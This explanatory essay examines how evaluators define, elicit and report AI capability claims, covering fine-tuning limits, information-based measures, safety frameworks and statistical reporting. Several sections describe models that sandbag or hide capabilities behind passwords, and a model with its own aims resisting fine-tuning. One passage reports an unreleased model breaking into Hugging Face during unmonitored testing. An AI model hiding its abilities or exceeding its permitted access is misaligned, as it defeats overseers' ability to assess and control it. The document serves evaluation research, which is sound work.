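If an evaluator may use any prompt at all, the prompt can contain the answer. Harding and Sharadin deal with this by requiring that the model try to do the task. *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues, 2024) limits the prompt instead. Under its definitions, a model exhibits a capability if it gives high-quality responses across a representative set of inputs, and possesses the capability if it would exhibit it under some "reasonable" prompt, meaning one that does not itself effectively provide the capability. For translating single words from French to English, the paper would allow a prompt that tells the model to imitate a professional translator, but not one that includes a French–English dictionary.

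The example is clear, but the rule uses the word "capability" to say which prompts are allowed, so it can't settle cases where we disagree about what the prompt provides. Suppose a prompt contains a grammar book and a short word list for a language the model has never seen, and the model then translates whole sentences. The prompt supplied the vocabulary and the rules, but a weaker model might be unable to use them. It seems best to say that the model can translate the language only with the book and word list.

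Allowing unlimited fine-tuning is even more permissive. If capability included whatever a system could do after any amount of training, a network with random parameters would already have every capability of the best existing model of the same design, because it could be trained to match that model. Harding and Sharadin point out that fine-tuning differs only in degree from training a new model that starts with the old one's parameters. A definition that permits fine-tuning therefore has to limit it.

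### Where the model ends and its aids begin

Whether a calculator or a pipeline counts as help depends on where we draw the boundary of the system. Harding and Sharadin propose that evaluators count a feature as part of the model to the extent that it stays the same in every evaluation of that model. This rule includes the parameters but not the prompt. Harding and Sharadin also exclude the software that divides text into tokens, even though developers train a model with one particular version of it. They do so because researchers sometimes vary it, and one team significantly improved language models' scores on a predecessor of ARC-AGI-3 by changing it.

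They also say that when the software around a model becomes complex enough, we should treat the combination as a new model, as MathArena did with its "Gemini agent".

One problem with the rule is that it makes the boundary depend on evaluators' habits. Suppose everyone who tests a model leaves its web search switched on. Under the rule, the search then counts as part of the model, and the model can report yesterday's news. If one evaluator later switches it off, the search becomes a background condition, although nobody has altered the model. People with different access may also draw different boundaries. An outside tester who cannot remove a company's system prompt or content filter has to count them as part of the system, while the company's own staff can test the parameters without them.

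Everyone in a discussion needs to draw the boundary in the same place, wherever that is. This matters most when comparing models. If a scaffold were inside the boundary for one model and outside it for another, the first would be credited with results it achieved with help that the second did not have.

### Lines between eliciting and teaching

*Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021), which introduced OpenAI's programming model Codex, made an early attempt to limit fine-tuning. The paper needed an account of capability to define misalignment. A model counts as misaligned if it gives an output the user doesn't want, although it is capable of giving the preferred output and of telling which one the user wants. In one experiment, the researchers put three solved problems before each new one. Codex wrote more bugs when those solutions contained subtle bugs, even when it was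 told to write correct code. Its better work after correct solutions showed that it was capable of writing fewer bugs.

The paper counts a model as capable of a task if prompting, or fine-tuning with "a much smaller quantity of data than used in pre-training", can make it do the task. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns from a very large amount of text. The paper also allows direct changes to the model's internals and any other technique that draws on latent capabilities without adding new ones. That last condition is circular, because it assumes we can already tell a latent capability from a new one. The limit on data is clearer, but a model could still learn a great deal within it. If a model was pretrained on 15 trillion tokens, 0.1% of that is 15 billion, or 100,000 textbooks of 150,000 tokens each.

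The Codex paper also lets an evaluator infer a capability from a model's success at another task that requires it. For example, a model that reliably gives the area of a rectangle seems to be able to multiply. But it might add repeatedly instead, and an evaluator who sees only the answers can't rule that out. Even a model that does multiply as one step of a longer calculation may be unable to report the product when asked.

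An evaluator could instead set a budget for elicitation as a share of the computing power used in pretraining, such as 1%. This is easy to check and gives a rough idea of what a well-funded group could achieve. But for a model that took 10²⁶ operations to train, 1% is 10²⁴, about three times what OpenAI used to train GPT-3 in 2020. A budget that size could teach the model many new skills. It would also be impractical for a long list of capabilities, since using 1% on each of 1,000 would take ten times as much computing power as pretraining. Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* describes a common approach that takes less computing power, in which developers prompt a "helpful-only" model, a version without the usual training to refuse. They can test many capabilities with the same version, whereas fine-tuning has to be done separately for each task.

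A limit on the number of examples, such as 1,000, has a different weakness, because examples can carry very different amounts of information. The answers to a thousand four-option multiple-choice questions contain at most 2,000 bits, while a thousand worked solutions could fill several textbooks. Limiting the number of parameters that training may change gives better control over how much training can add. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* reports that training 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters can close up to half of the performance gap between a pretrained model and a fully fine-tuned one, and that closing 95% of it takes thousands to tens of thousands.

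At 16 bits each, 100 parameters hold 200 bytes, about as much as 200 letters of text. That seems too little to teach a model to reason about science or mathematics, so most of the skill was presumably there already. But some of the gap may arise because the pretrained model loses marks on answers it knows but doesn't present in the required form, and a few parameters might be enough to correct that.

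### Measuring how much the training taught

Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, measure the information that a model absorbs from training. They start from how surprised the model is by each correct answer, in the technical sense of −log₂ p, where *p* is the probability that the model gave that answer. A probability of one half means 1 bit of surprise, and one eighth means 3 bits. For *n* training examples, the excess description length is:

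EDL = (ℓ₁ + ℓ₂ + … + ℓₙ) − nL

Here ℓᵢ is the surprise at example *i* just before the model trains on it, and *L* is the finished model's average surprise at new examples. The measure therefore adds up how much worse the model did while learning than it does afterwards.

Suppose Models G and H both start by guessing on yes-or-no questions, with 1 bit of surprise per question, and both end at 0.1 bits after 100 examples. Model G reaches that level after five examples, so its total surprise is 5 + 9.5 = 14.5 bits. Subtracting 100 × 0.1 = 10 bits, the total if it had been at its final level throughout, leaves 4.5 bits. Model H needs 60 examples, so its result is 60 + 4 − 10 = 54 bits. The two models have the same scores as each other before and after training, but Model H had much more to learn. If the labels were random, neither model could improve on new questions, and the measure would be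 about zero.

Elicitation can take very little information because it may only have to indicate which of the model's existing skills to use. Donoway and colleagues note that "What is 2 + 2?" could have the answer "4", "2 × 2" or "a simple addition problem". One example may be enough to show which answer the questioner wants, but it would not teach addition to a model that couldn't add. *Bits That Count*, which uses the same measure, finds that a single example is sometimes enough to bring out a large part of a model's best performance, and that teaching takes orders of magnitude more information.

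The best evidence that the measure tracks a real difference comes from an experiment in which Donoway and colleagues controlled what the model already knew. They taught it a skill, such as multiplication in one notation, then measured how much information it needed for a task that used the skill. They report that the earlier teaching reduced this amount by a factor of roughly 10 to 100. They also report that, as the training set grows, the information gained per example falls steadily in elicitation but may rise at first in teaching.

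This is a more principled line than a fixed budget, but it still requires choices. Another training algorithm could give a different figure for the same model and data. The figure also depends on the mix of test questions. A rule that saves 1 bit on 1% of the questions improves the average by only 0.01 bits, even if those are the questions a safety team cares about. A partly trained model will fall somewhere between eliciting and teaching, so someone has to decide how many bits are too many. They also have to decide what performance the training should reach, which brings back the choice of a success rate. The analysis so far covers only training on examples with given answers, so it doesn't settle whether reinforcement learning adds capabilities.

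### Models built to hide a capability

With an ordinary model, we can't be sure whether fine-tuning has revealed a capability or created it. Greenblatt and colleagues avoided this uncertainty by training models to hide known capabilities. A password-locked model does its best work when the prompt contains a password and imitates a much weaker model when it doesn't. The researchers then tried to elicit the model's best performance without the password, using its performance with the password as the target.

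The experiments used models of about 7 billion parameters, which are small and old by current standards. In the programming task, a 7-billion-parameter model learned to imitate the poor answers of a 1-billion-parameter model. Other tasks included mathematics problems, multiple-choice questions and explaining mistakes in code. The researchers scored each model by the share of problems it solved when it always chose the most probable token.

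For tasks with long answers, fine-tuning on one good demonstration was often enough to recover most of the hidden performance, and 512 demonstrations worked little better than four. The multiple-choice questions took a few hundred demonstrations, probably because each answer carries so little information. Training on some problems also restored performance on others, including some that the researchers had locked with a different password. For explanations of coding mistakes, however, performance after fine-tuning on good demonstrations stayed well below performance with the password.

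Poor demonstrations, written by a weaker model, were less effective. The locked model ended up better than the weaker model but did not regain its full performance, however many demonstrations it saw. Reinforcement learning could often recover most of the missing performance if the researchers could recognise good answers and the model started from reasonable attempts. Greenblatt and colleagues therefore warn that fine-tuning may be unreliable when a model's hidden ability exceeds that of anyone who could write demonstrations.

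Hofstätter, Van Der Weij and colleagues (2025), in *The Elicitation Game*, made the hiding more robust. They trained the model's internal representations, as well as its answers, to differ when the password was missing. On multiple-choice questions, prompting still recovered the hidden capability. Steering, which alters the model's internal activity while it runs, did not. On a programming task, only fine-tuning recovered it. The verdict on the programming model therefore depends on what the evaluator allows:

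| What the evaluator allows | Can the model write the programs? |
|---|---|
| An ordinary request | No |
| Prompting or steering without the password | No |
| A prompt that contains the password | Yes |
| Fine-tuning | Yes |

Under Greenblatt and colleagues' definition, the model has the capability all along, because a password contains no information about how to write a program. These experiments are strong evidence that a capability can exist when no ordinary test reveals it. They give some support to a lean definition, since the hidden skill doesn't depend on whether anyone knows the password. But the evidence for the skill is what the model does when given the password, and giving it the password is a form of elicitation.

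Fine-tuning can reveal hidden skills in locked models, but it may teach new skills to other models. To help tell the difference, an evaluator could give the same demonstrations to a model known to lack the skill. If one demonstration raised the locked model's score from 10% to 60% and left the other model at 10%, the demonstration could hardly have taught the skill by itself. If both improved equally, the evaluator would have learned much less about whether the locked model already had the skill.

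*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) reports successes with fine-tuning but cautions that a model that hides its abilities for reasons of its own may be harder to test than one that researchers have locked. The study tested one team of auditors on ten specially prepared models, and a single team was too few to estimate how often sandbagging would escape detection. Several promising methods came only after the game, when the researchers knew which models were sandbagging, so their success is weak evidence that auditors could use them in practice.

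*Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) tries to use only knowledge that an evaluator would have. It compares a model's internal activity when it sandbags with its activity when it answers honestly. Supplying the password would be the easiest way to get honest answers, but an evaluator who knew the password would not need the method. The researchers therefore use another technique, which recovers only part of the performance, and use the results to search for the relevant parts of the network.

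For a model with aims of its own, one could define capability by whether it would do the task if success served those aims. This definition would cover a model that resisted fine-tuning. It is close to how we think about people, who may do badly on a test because they want to fail it. But an evaluator would need to know the model's aims and make it believe that success would advance them, which is much harder than supplying a few demonstrations.

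### Choosing a limit for a particular use

The right limit on elicitation depends mostly on who will have access to the system and what they could do with it. Ordinary requests are enough to test a product with fixed settings, such as the hospital's assistant. If a company lets the public send any prompt to a model but keeps the parameters private, it should look for the best performance that any reasonable prompt can produce. Greenblatt and colleagues say their definition suits this case and leaves out what people could do by fine-tuning the model.

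A developer that publishes the parameters should include fine-tuning, because anyone who downloads them can train the model further. It should even include some training that teaches the model new skills. If a criminal group could give a model a dangerous skill for $1,000, it matters little in practice whether the model already had it. The distinction still helps to predict the cost, since a latent skill may need only a few examples, while a missing one could need a large, specialised dataset.

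The limit should also allow for later discoveries. Hofstätter and colleagues note that people have sometimes found latent capabilities long after a model's release. If a company runs the model on its own servers, it can then change the safeguards or withdraw the model. A company can't recall copies of parameters it has published, so it has more reason to try expensive elicitation methods before publishing them, even if few users could afford those methods at the time.

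## Writing a capability claim that others can check

Suppose an evaluator wants to know whether a language model can find a hidden security flaw in a program and write code that exploits it. With a plain prompt, the model succeeds in 5% of attempts. With a good scaffold, which lets it run the program and test its ideas, it succeeds in 40%. If every program gives it the same chance and the attempts are independent, the evaluator can also work out how often ten attempts with the scaffold would include at least one success, and how often all ten would succeed:

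pass@10 = 1 − 0.6¹⁰ ≈ 99.4%

pass^10 = 0.4¹⁰ ≈ 0.01%

All four figures describe the same model, but a newspaper could use the 5% to report that the model nearly always fails, or the 99.4% to report that it can break into almost anything.

Even a figure like 40% is ambiguous unless the claim states the conditions. It could be the success rate for one attempt with the scaffold, or the chance of at least one success in ten attempts with the plain prompt, which succeeds 5% of the time (1 − 0.95¹⁰ = 40.1%). The first requires building the scaffold, while the second requires someone who can tell which of the ten answers is right.

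### How official documents word capability

More than 100 experts wrote the second International AI Safety Report, published in February 2026. Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards* gives the report's first central question as "what can GPAI do today", where GPAI means general-purpose AI. The question is a reasonable way to introduce a large subject, but it doesn't specify a success rate or an elicitation method, so anyone answering it has to supply both.

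AI companies need more precise wording for their safety frameworks, which list capabilities that would call for stronger safeguards. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two levels, High and Critical, and a model that reaches Critical needs safeguards even during development. One way to reach Critical in cybersecurity is for a "tool-augmented model" to find and develop working zero-day exploits in "many hardened real-world critical systems" without human intervention. A zero-day exploit uses a flaw that the software's makers don't yet know about.

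"Tool-augmented" makes some elicitation part of the threshold. "Many" refers to a number of systems and implies no particular success rate. A model that breaks into 3% of its targets would break into 30 systems out of a thousand, which may well be many, but only about one out of 40.

Elsewhere in the framework, OpenAI says that it aims to elicit a model's capabilities by testing it at its highest settings, in a version that rarely refuses, with the best scaffolds available. It also mentions fine-tuning for cases where it will release the parameters. It treats the result of any one round of elicitation as a lower bound on what people might later get from the model. For its automated tests, the company chooses in advance a level of performance that would suggest the model has reached a threshold. An internal advisory group then weighs all the evidence, which includes evidence about reliability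 even though the definition doesn't mention it.

In September 2026 the company applied this threshold to Astra. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, "with the right tools and access" the model can find unknown flaws and develop exploits for them across many well-protected systems, without a person guiding each step. The quoted condition makes the claim depend on elicitation. But the sentence doesn't specify which tools are needed or how often the model succeeds, so an outside tester would need more information to test it.

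Capability claims can affect how closely a developer monitors a model. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes stricter isolation for work involving Astra and closer monitoring of the model whenever it uses tools. The company estimates that its new monitoring takes roughly 20% as much computing power as running the monitored models. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reports that an unreleased OpenAI model broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, during testing. OpenAI was not monitoring that model because, according to its chief scientist, the company had underestimated what the model could do. OpenAI says it will revise its safety framework.

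Two of the four thresholds in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) concern what people could do with a model, and neither gives a success rate. One covers systems "with the ability to significantly help" people with basic technical backgrounds to make and use chemical or biological weapons. The other covers models with which a well-resourced team could develop new weapons without recruiting one of the few specialists it would otherwise need. A footnote gives the example of a programme with millions of dollars and recent PhD graduates from top universities, which implies that elicitation is limited to what such a team could manage.

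The policy used to be more specific. According to its changelog, an earlier version had evaluators use 1% of compute for elicitation. In October 2024, Anthropic replaced that rule with a requirement to match the elicitation effort it expects from adversaries, because it had found that specific methods may become outdated.

Anthropic's threshold for automated research comes closest to including reliability. A model meets it if it could replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost. None of those employees would be left to correct the model's mistakes, so the threshold implies that the model must be dependable. The cost limit also restricts elicitation. If one attempt at a piece of research costs half as much as having an employee do it, the limit allows at most ten attempts, and fewer if choosing among them adds to the cost.

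| Wording | Success rate | Elicitation |
|---|---|---|
| The Safety Report's question, as Inside Privacy gives it | Absent | Absent |
| OpenAI's Critical threshold for cybersecurity | Absent, though "many" sets a vague minimum | Stated in part, with details elsewhere in the framework |
| OpenAI's claim about Astra | Absent, with "many" again | Stated without detail |
| Anthropic's weapons thresholds | Absent | Implied by the kind of user |
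| Anthropic's research threshold | Implied by replacing the staff | Limited by cost |

### What evaluators write down

METR distinguishes spurious failures from real ones. A spurious failure, such as a refusal or a bug that cuts off part of the instructions, has little to do with the underlying skill and has an easy fix that would work on almost any task. A real failure has no obvious fix, as when a model misunderstands a difficult technical concept. METR also recognises trade-offs, where a fix would help on one task but might do harm on others. For example, a model may check every step so carefully that it runs out of tokens, but telling it to hurry could make it careless on other tasks.

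An evaluator who finds a spurious failure can fix the fault and rerun the task, or count the run as a success. This choice can change the verdict. Suppose that 20 of 100 runs succeed, 20 fail for spurious reasons and 60 fail for real ones. The success rate is 20% if every failure counts. If the evaluator fixes and reruns the 20 spurious failures, and they then succeed as often as the other 80 runs, the rate is 25%. If all 20 count as successes, it is 40%. A published claim should therefore state how many failures the evaluator set aside and how the evaluator handled them.

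The UK AI Security Institute's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* describes a checklist for the institute's own researchers. They establish a baseline, run a pilot study, and guard against leaks between elicitation data and test data. They record which methods helped and which didn't, so that colleagues don't repeat the failed ones. The institute also cites research in which elicitation improved models as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute would have, so an unreported change of scaffold can matter as much as a change of model.

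The institute calls elicitation "part science, part craft", and the craft part makes capability claims harder to check because a skilled prompt writer may not be able to explain why one prompt works better than another. But the writer can publish the prompt, and others can run it without understanding why it works.

Jo and Wilson propose a short form, the Evaluation Card, for the assumptions behind a score. It has four parts:

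1. The meaning of capability, or what a higher score should mean.
2. The structure of the tasks, such as whether they vary in difficulty or draw on separate skills.
3. The sources of systematic variation, and which of them the evaluator averaged over or held fixed.
4. Robustness checks, meaning whether the conclusion survives under other plausible theories of capability.

Their own experiments show how to fill in the third part. They averaged over different wordings of each question, held the sampling settings fixed, took one answer per question rather than the best of several, and tested without long earlier conversations. A reader can see that the results don't cover a user who asks ten times and keeps the best answer.

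For the model that looks for security flaws, the third part of the card would show the difference between the 5% and the 40%. The card has no separate entry for how often a model must succeed to count as able to do a task, or for who will use the result. An evaluator could include the required success rate under the meaning of capability, but might easily forget to.

*Eval Factsheets* (Bordes, Ross and colleagues, 2025) offers a longer form with 27 questions, some mandatory and some recommended. The form mainly documents the test, including its purpose, where its questions came from, and who or what judges the answers. It suits the makers of a benchmark better than somebody reporting one model's result, who also has to describe that model's prompt and scaffold.

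### How research papers report capability

Academic papers often leave out these details. *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) searched for papers about language models dated between January 2022 and April 2026 and found 112,303 records, of which 18,574 evaluated models and met its other criteria. About 52.5% of the abstracts drew conclusions about "AI" in general instead of the models tested. Among papers on reasoning models, which can work through a problem before answering, only 21.2% of the full texts and 2.2% of the abstracts disclosed whether the reasoning was switched on.

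They also compared each paper's models with the best one publicly available at the time of testing, using Epoch AI's capabilities index. The median gap was 10.45 points, about 1.3 times the difference between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5. The gap was growing by about four points a year.

The size of this gap is uncertain, because only 18.4% of the full-text papers gave the date of their tests, and Gringras and Salahshoor had to estimate many of the other dates. Among the 746 papers that gave a date and tested a model with an index score, the median gap was 3.52 points. Researchers who record the date may choose newer models, so this figure could be too low for the literature as a whole. The findings about "AI" in general and about reasoning settings don't depend on the dates, and they matter more for the wording of claims.

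Gringras and Salahshoor imagine a study that tests GPT-4o mini, a small, inexpensive model, without reasoning, tools or web search. The abstract concludes that language models fail at clinical diagnosis, and a newspaper shortens this to "AI fails at clinical diagnosis". A doctor who reads either one cannot tell that the result concerns one small model under minimal elicitation.

Small omissions can add up. If nine separate choices each keep 95% of a model's performance, and their effects multiply, the test shows only 63% of what the model could do. If each keeps 90%, the figure is 39%. Gringras and Salahshoor acknowledge that real choices interact and can make up for one another. Their example based on published scores ends at about 12% of the best performance, but it is weaker evidence about elicitation because four of its steps also switch to a different model.

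They propose VERSIO-AI, a 13-item checklist for authors that journals and funders would enforce. The audit shows that readers often lack the information to judge a study's conclusions for themselves. It cannot show how many of those conclusions were wrong, because it did not rerun any of the studies with better models or better elicitation.

### When a hundred attempts all fail

Claims that a model cannot do something need particular care. Suppose a safety team asks a model to carry out a dangerous task 100 times under fixed conditions, and it fails every time. If its true success rate is *p*, the chance of this result is (1 − p)¹⁰⁰. Setting that chance to 5% gives the highest rate that the test leaves plausible at the usual 95% level of confidence:

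(1 − p)¹⁰⁰ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3%

If the true success rate is about 3%, another 100 attempts have a 95% chance of including at least one success. The team could therefore report that the model "cannot" do the task, and an attacker could then get it to succeed in the same number of attempts.

The 3% is the highest success rate that the test leaves plausible, and the true rate may be zero. Someone who initially considered every success rate from 0 to 100% equally likely would put the chance of at least one success in the next 100 attempts at about 50% after seeing the 100 failures. That starting assumption is too pessimistic for most dangerous tasks, but the team would need other evidence to justify a more optimistic one.

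If a system never succeeds, 1,000 attempts rule out success rates above about 0.3%, and 10,000 attempts lower that limit to about 0.03%. To be 95% confident that an attacker has less than a 5% chance of success, a team needs about 58 tests, all without a success, for every attempt the attacker might make. For an attacker who makes 100 attempts, that is more than 5,800 tests.

The attempts also have to be independent. If the sampling procedure always picks the most probable token, 100 runs of the same prompt should all give the same answer, which amounts to a single test. If the team instead tries each of 100 programs once, the sample might leave out a rare type of program on which the model always succeeds. Repeating the test on the same 100 programs would never reveal this.

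This arithmetic applies only to the elicitation method tested, which is another reason for OpenAI to treat its results as a lower bound. More tests reduce statistical uncertainty, but only better elicitation can show whether the prompt was the problem. The team could accurately report "no successes in 100 attempts with this prompt and scaffold, which makes a success rate above 3% unlikely under the same conditions".

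### Ruling out danger and vouching for usefulness

The purpose of an evaluation affects almost every choice in its design. A safety team trying to rule out a danger should look for the best performance an attacker could get, and even a rare success may be enough to worry about. A company vouching for a product should test it as customers will use it, and usually has to require a high success rate.

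| Choice | To rule out danger | To vouch for usefulness |
|---|---|---|
| Elicitation | The best an attacker could manage | What ordinary users will do |
| Required success rate | Low, with several attempts allowed | High, often on the first attempt |
| Refusals and software faults | Repair them, or count them as successes | Count them as failures if customers would meet them |
| Range of uncertainty | Report the upper end | Report the lower end |

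Bordes and colleagues distinguish four purposes of evaluation: guiding development, choosing between models, judging whether a system is ready for deployment, and advancing research. They note that the priorities for these purposes often conflict and that evaluations for deployment favour conservatism. Even then, evaluators need to be clear about their purpose, because being conservative means counting doubtful successes when assessing danger but not when assessing usefulness.

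Jo and Wilson observe that people frequently reuse benchmark scores to support claims about generality, safety or progress without rechecking the original assumptions. The four figures for the flaw-finding model show how this can mislead. A software company might read in a safety report that the model can find a flaw in almost any program, which is true when the model has ten attempts and the scaffold. If the company then tries the model once on each of ten programs with a plain prompt, there is a 60% chance that it will find no flaws.

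The opposite mistake is more dangerous. Suppose the company reports that the model can't find security flaws, because it succeeded in only 5% of attempts with a plain prompt. A developer who took this as evidence of safety might release the model without safeguards against hackers. But an attacker who used the scaffold and made ten attempts at a program would succeed 99.4% of the time.

### What users can do with a model

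Several of the companies' thresholds concern what people can do with a model's help. OpenAI's High threshold for biology requires "meaningful counterfactual assistance" to novices, compared with the tools available in 2021. "Counterfactual" means that the help has to make a difference. The relevant quantity is therefore:

uplift = P(user succeeds with the model) − P(user succeeds without it)

A model could answer 90% of written questions about a laboratory procedure correctly and still provide little uplift. If 8% of novices complete the procedure without the model and 10% complete it with the model, the uplift is two percentage points. It may be this small because novices ask the wrong questions, fail to notice a wrong answer, or spill the sample.

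*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (February 2026) tested this kind of help in a randomised trial of 153 novices working in a real laboratory. Help from mid-2025 AI models made no significant difference to whether the novices completed a core set of biology tasks. This is better evidence about novices than any written test of the models, because the participants had to do the laboratory work themselves.

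The result doesn't show that the models lacked the relevant knowledge, or that the help had no effect. If a trial of this size had two roughly equal groups, and the model doubled a novice's true chance of success from 10% to 20%, the trial would find a statistically significant difference only about 40% of the time. The finding also concerns models from mid-2025 and shouldn't be applied to later ones without a new trial.

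Users with more expertise may get much more from the same model. The AI Security Institute notes that malicious actors differ in how well they can apply elicitation techniques, whether they know enough to write good prompts and judge the answers, and how much computing power they have. With the flaw-finding model, an expert who can recognise a working exploit has a 40% chance of getting one by asking ten times with a plain prompt. A novice who can't tell which answers work and picks one of the ten at random has a 5% chance.

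Companies therefore need both kinds of evidence. OpenAI uses automated tests as proxies and can then order what it calls deep dives, which may include laboratory studies. The automated tests are quicker and can cover every new model. A report on either should make clear whether it describes what the model can do alone or what a particular kind of person can do with it.

### A template for a complete claim

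This template collects the details that another evaluator would need. The example continues with the flaw-finding model, here called Model M.

| What to state | Example |
|---|---|
| System | Model M, version 2, without the company's content filter |
| Tasks | 200 small programs in the language C, each with one planted flaw |
| Success condition | The model's code makes the program crash at the flaw |
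| Elicitation | A published prompt and scaffold, which the evaluator chose using 30 other programs |
| Limits | A command line, no internet access, and 200,000 tokens per attempt |
| Attempts and selection | One attempt at each program, with no choice among answers |
| Result | 80 successes, or 40%, with a 95% range of 33% to 47% |
| Failures set aside | Four crashes of the testing software, which the evaluator repaired and ran again |
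| Date | December 2026 |
| Purpose and user | Screening code that a security engineer will then check |

A shorter version could read: "In December 2026, Model M found the planted flaw in 40% of small C programs, using a published scaffold and one attempt per program." Readers can find the remaining details in the full record.

A second team could test this claim by running the same scaffold on 200 new programs of the same kind. If it succeeded on only 40, or 20%, chance alone would be very unlikely to explain the difference from the original result, and the claim would be in doubt unless the new programs were harder. If the evaluator had written only that Model M "can find security flaws", both the original result and the second team's would have been compatible with the claim.

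The template also shows what the evaluator has not tested. With only one attempt at each program, the evaluator can't tell whether the model fails at random or always on the same programs. Ten attempts at each would raise its success rate to 99.4% in the first case and leave it at 40% in the second. The evaluator therefore has to run repeated attempts before making a claim about them.

An evaluator making a claim about danger would fill in the same lines differently. The evaluator might report that a team of experts used fine-tuning and the best scaffolds they could build, made 3,000 independent attempts at a dangerous task, and never succeeded. That result would make a success rate above 0.1% unlikely for attackers using the same methods. The purpose line should state which attackers the claim covers, so that nobody later applies it to a better-equipped group.

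### Whether anyone could use such claims

One may object that claims this long would make it impossible to talk about capability. People say that a friend can swim without mentioning the water temperature. A minister deciding on a new law doesn't need to know the token limit, and few readers will study a form with 13 or 27 entries. A more serious objection is that a result about 200 small programs in one scaffold may be correct and still be of little help to someone who wants to know about large programs or next month's scaffold. People want general claims because these help them predict.

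Jo and Wilson discuss a related view, that benchmarks are rough tools for engineers, who need simple scores to improve their systems quickly. They accept that such benchmarks are legitimate, but reply that stating the assumptions need not slow anyone down and prevents misunderstandings when other people use the results. When an engineer compares two versions of a model in the same scaffold, a full record seems unnecessary until people outside the team use the score, because the engineer's colleagues already know the conditions.

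A short claim for general readers can omit any condition that doesn't change the verdict. If a model adds two-digit numbers correctly 99.9% of the time under every ordinary prompt, "it can add two-digit numbers" is a good claim. A short claim about the flaw-finding model should mention both the scaffold, which raises its success rate from 5% to 40%, and repeated attempts, which raise it to 99.4%. Evaluators can find out which conditions matter by varying them, much as they try other theories of capability for the Evaluation Card. This takes work, but it also supports more general claims, because a result that holds across many changes of prompt and scaffold is more likely to hold after the next one.

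The objection is stronger against putting every detail into a law or a company framework. A threshold has to apply to models and elicitation methods that don't exist yet, and a fixed rule may soon be out of date, as Anthropic found with its 1% rule. General wording is reasonable in those documents. But when a company announces that a particular model has or hasn't reached the threshold, the model and the tests already exist, and the company can describe them in full.

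A company sometimes should not publish its complete claim. For example, a prompt that gets a model to produce a working cyberattack would help criminals as well as evaluators. The company can still write the complete claim and show it to independent testers. Anthropic has a similar arrangement for its risk reports. If a report covers a model that has reached the threshold for automated AI research, and the public version leaves out important information, Anthropic commits to having at least one outside reviewer examine the report with only legally necessary redactions and comment on it publicly.
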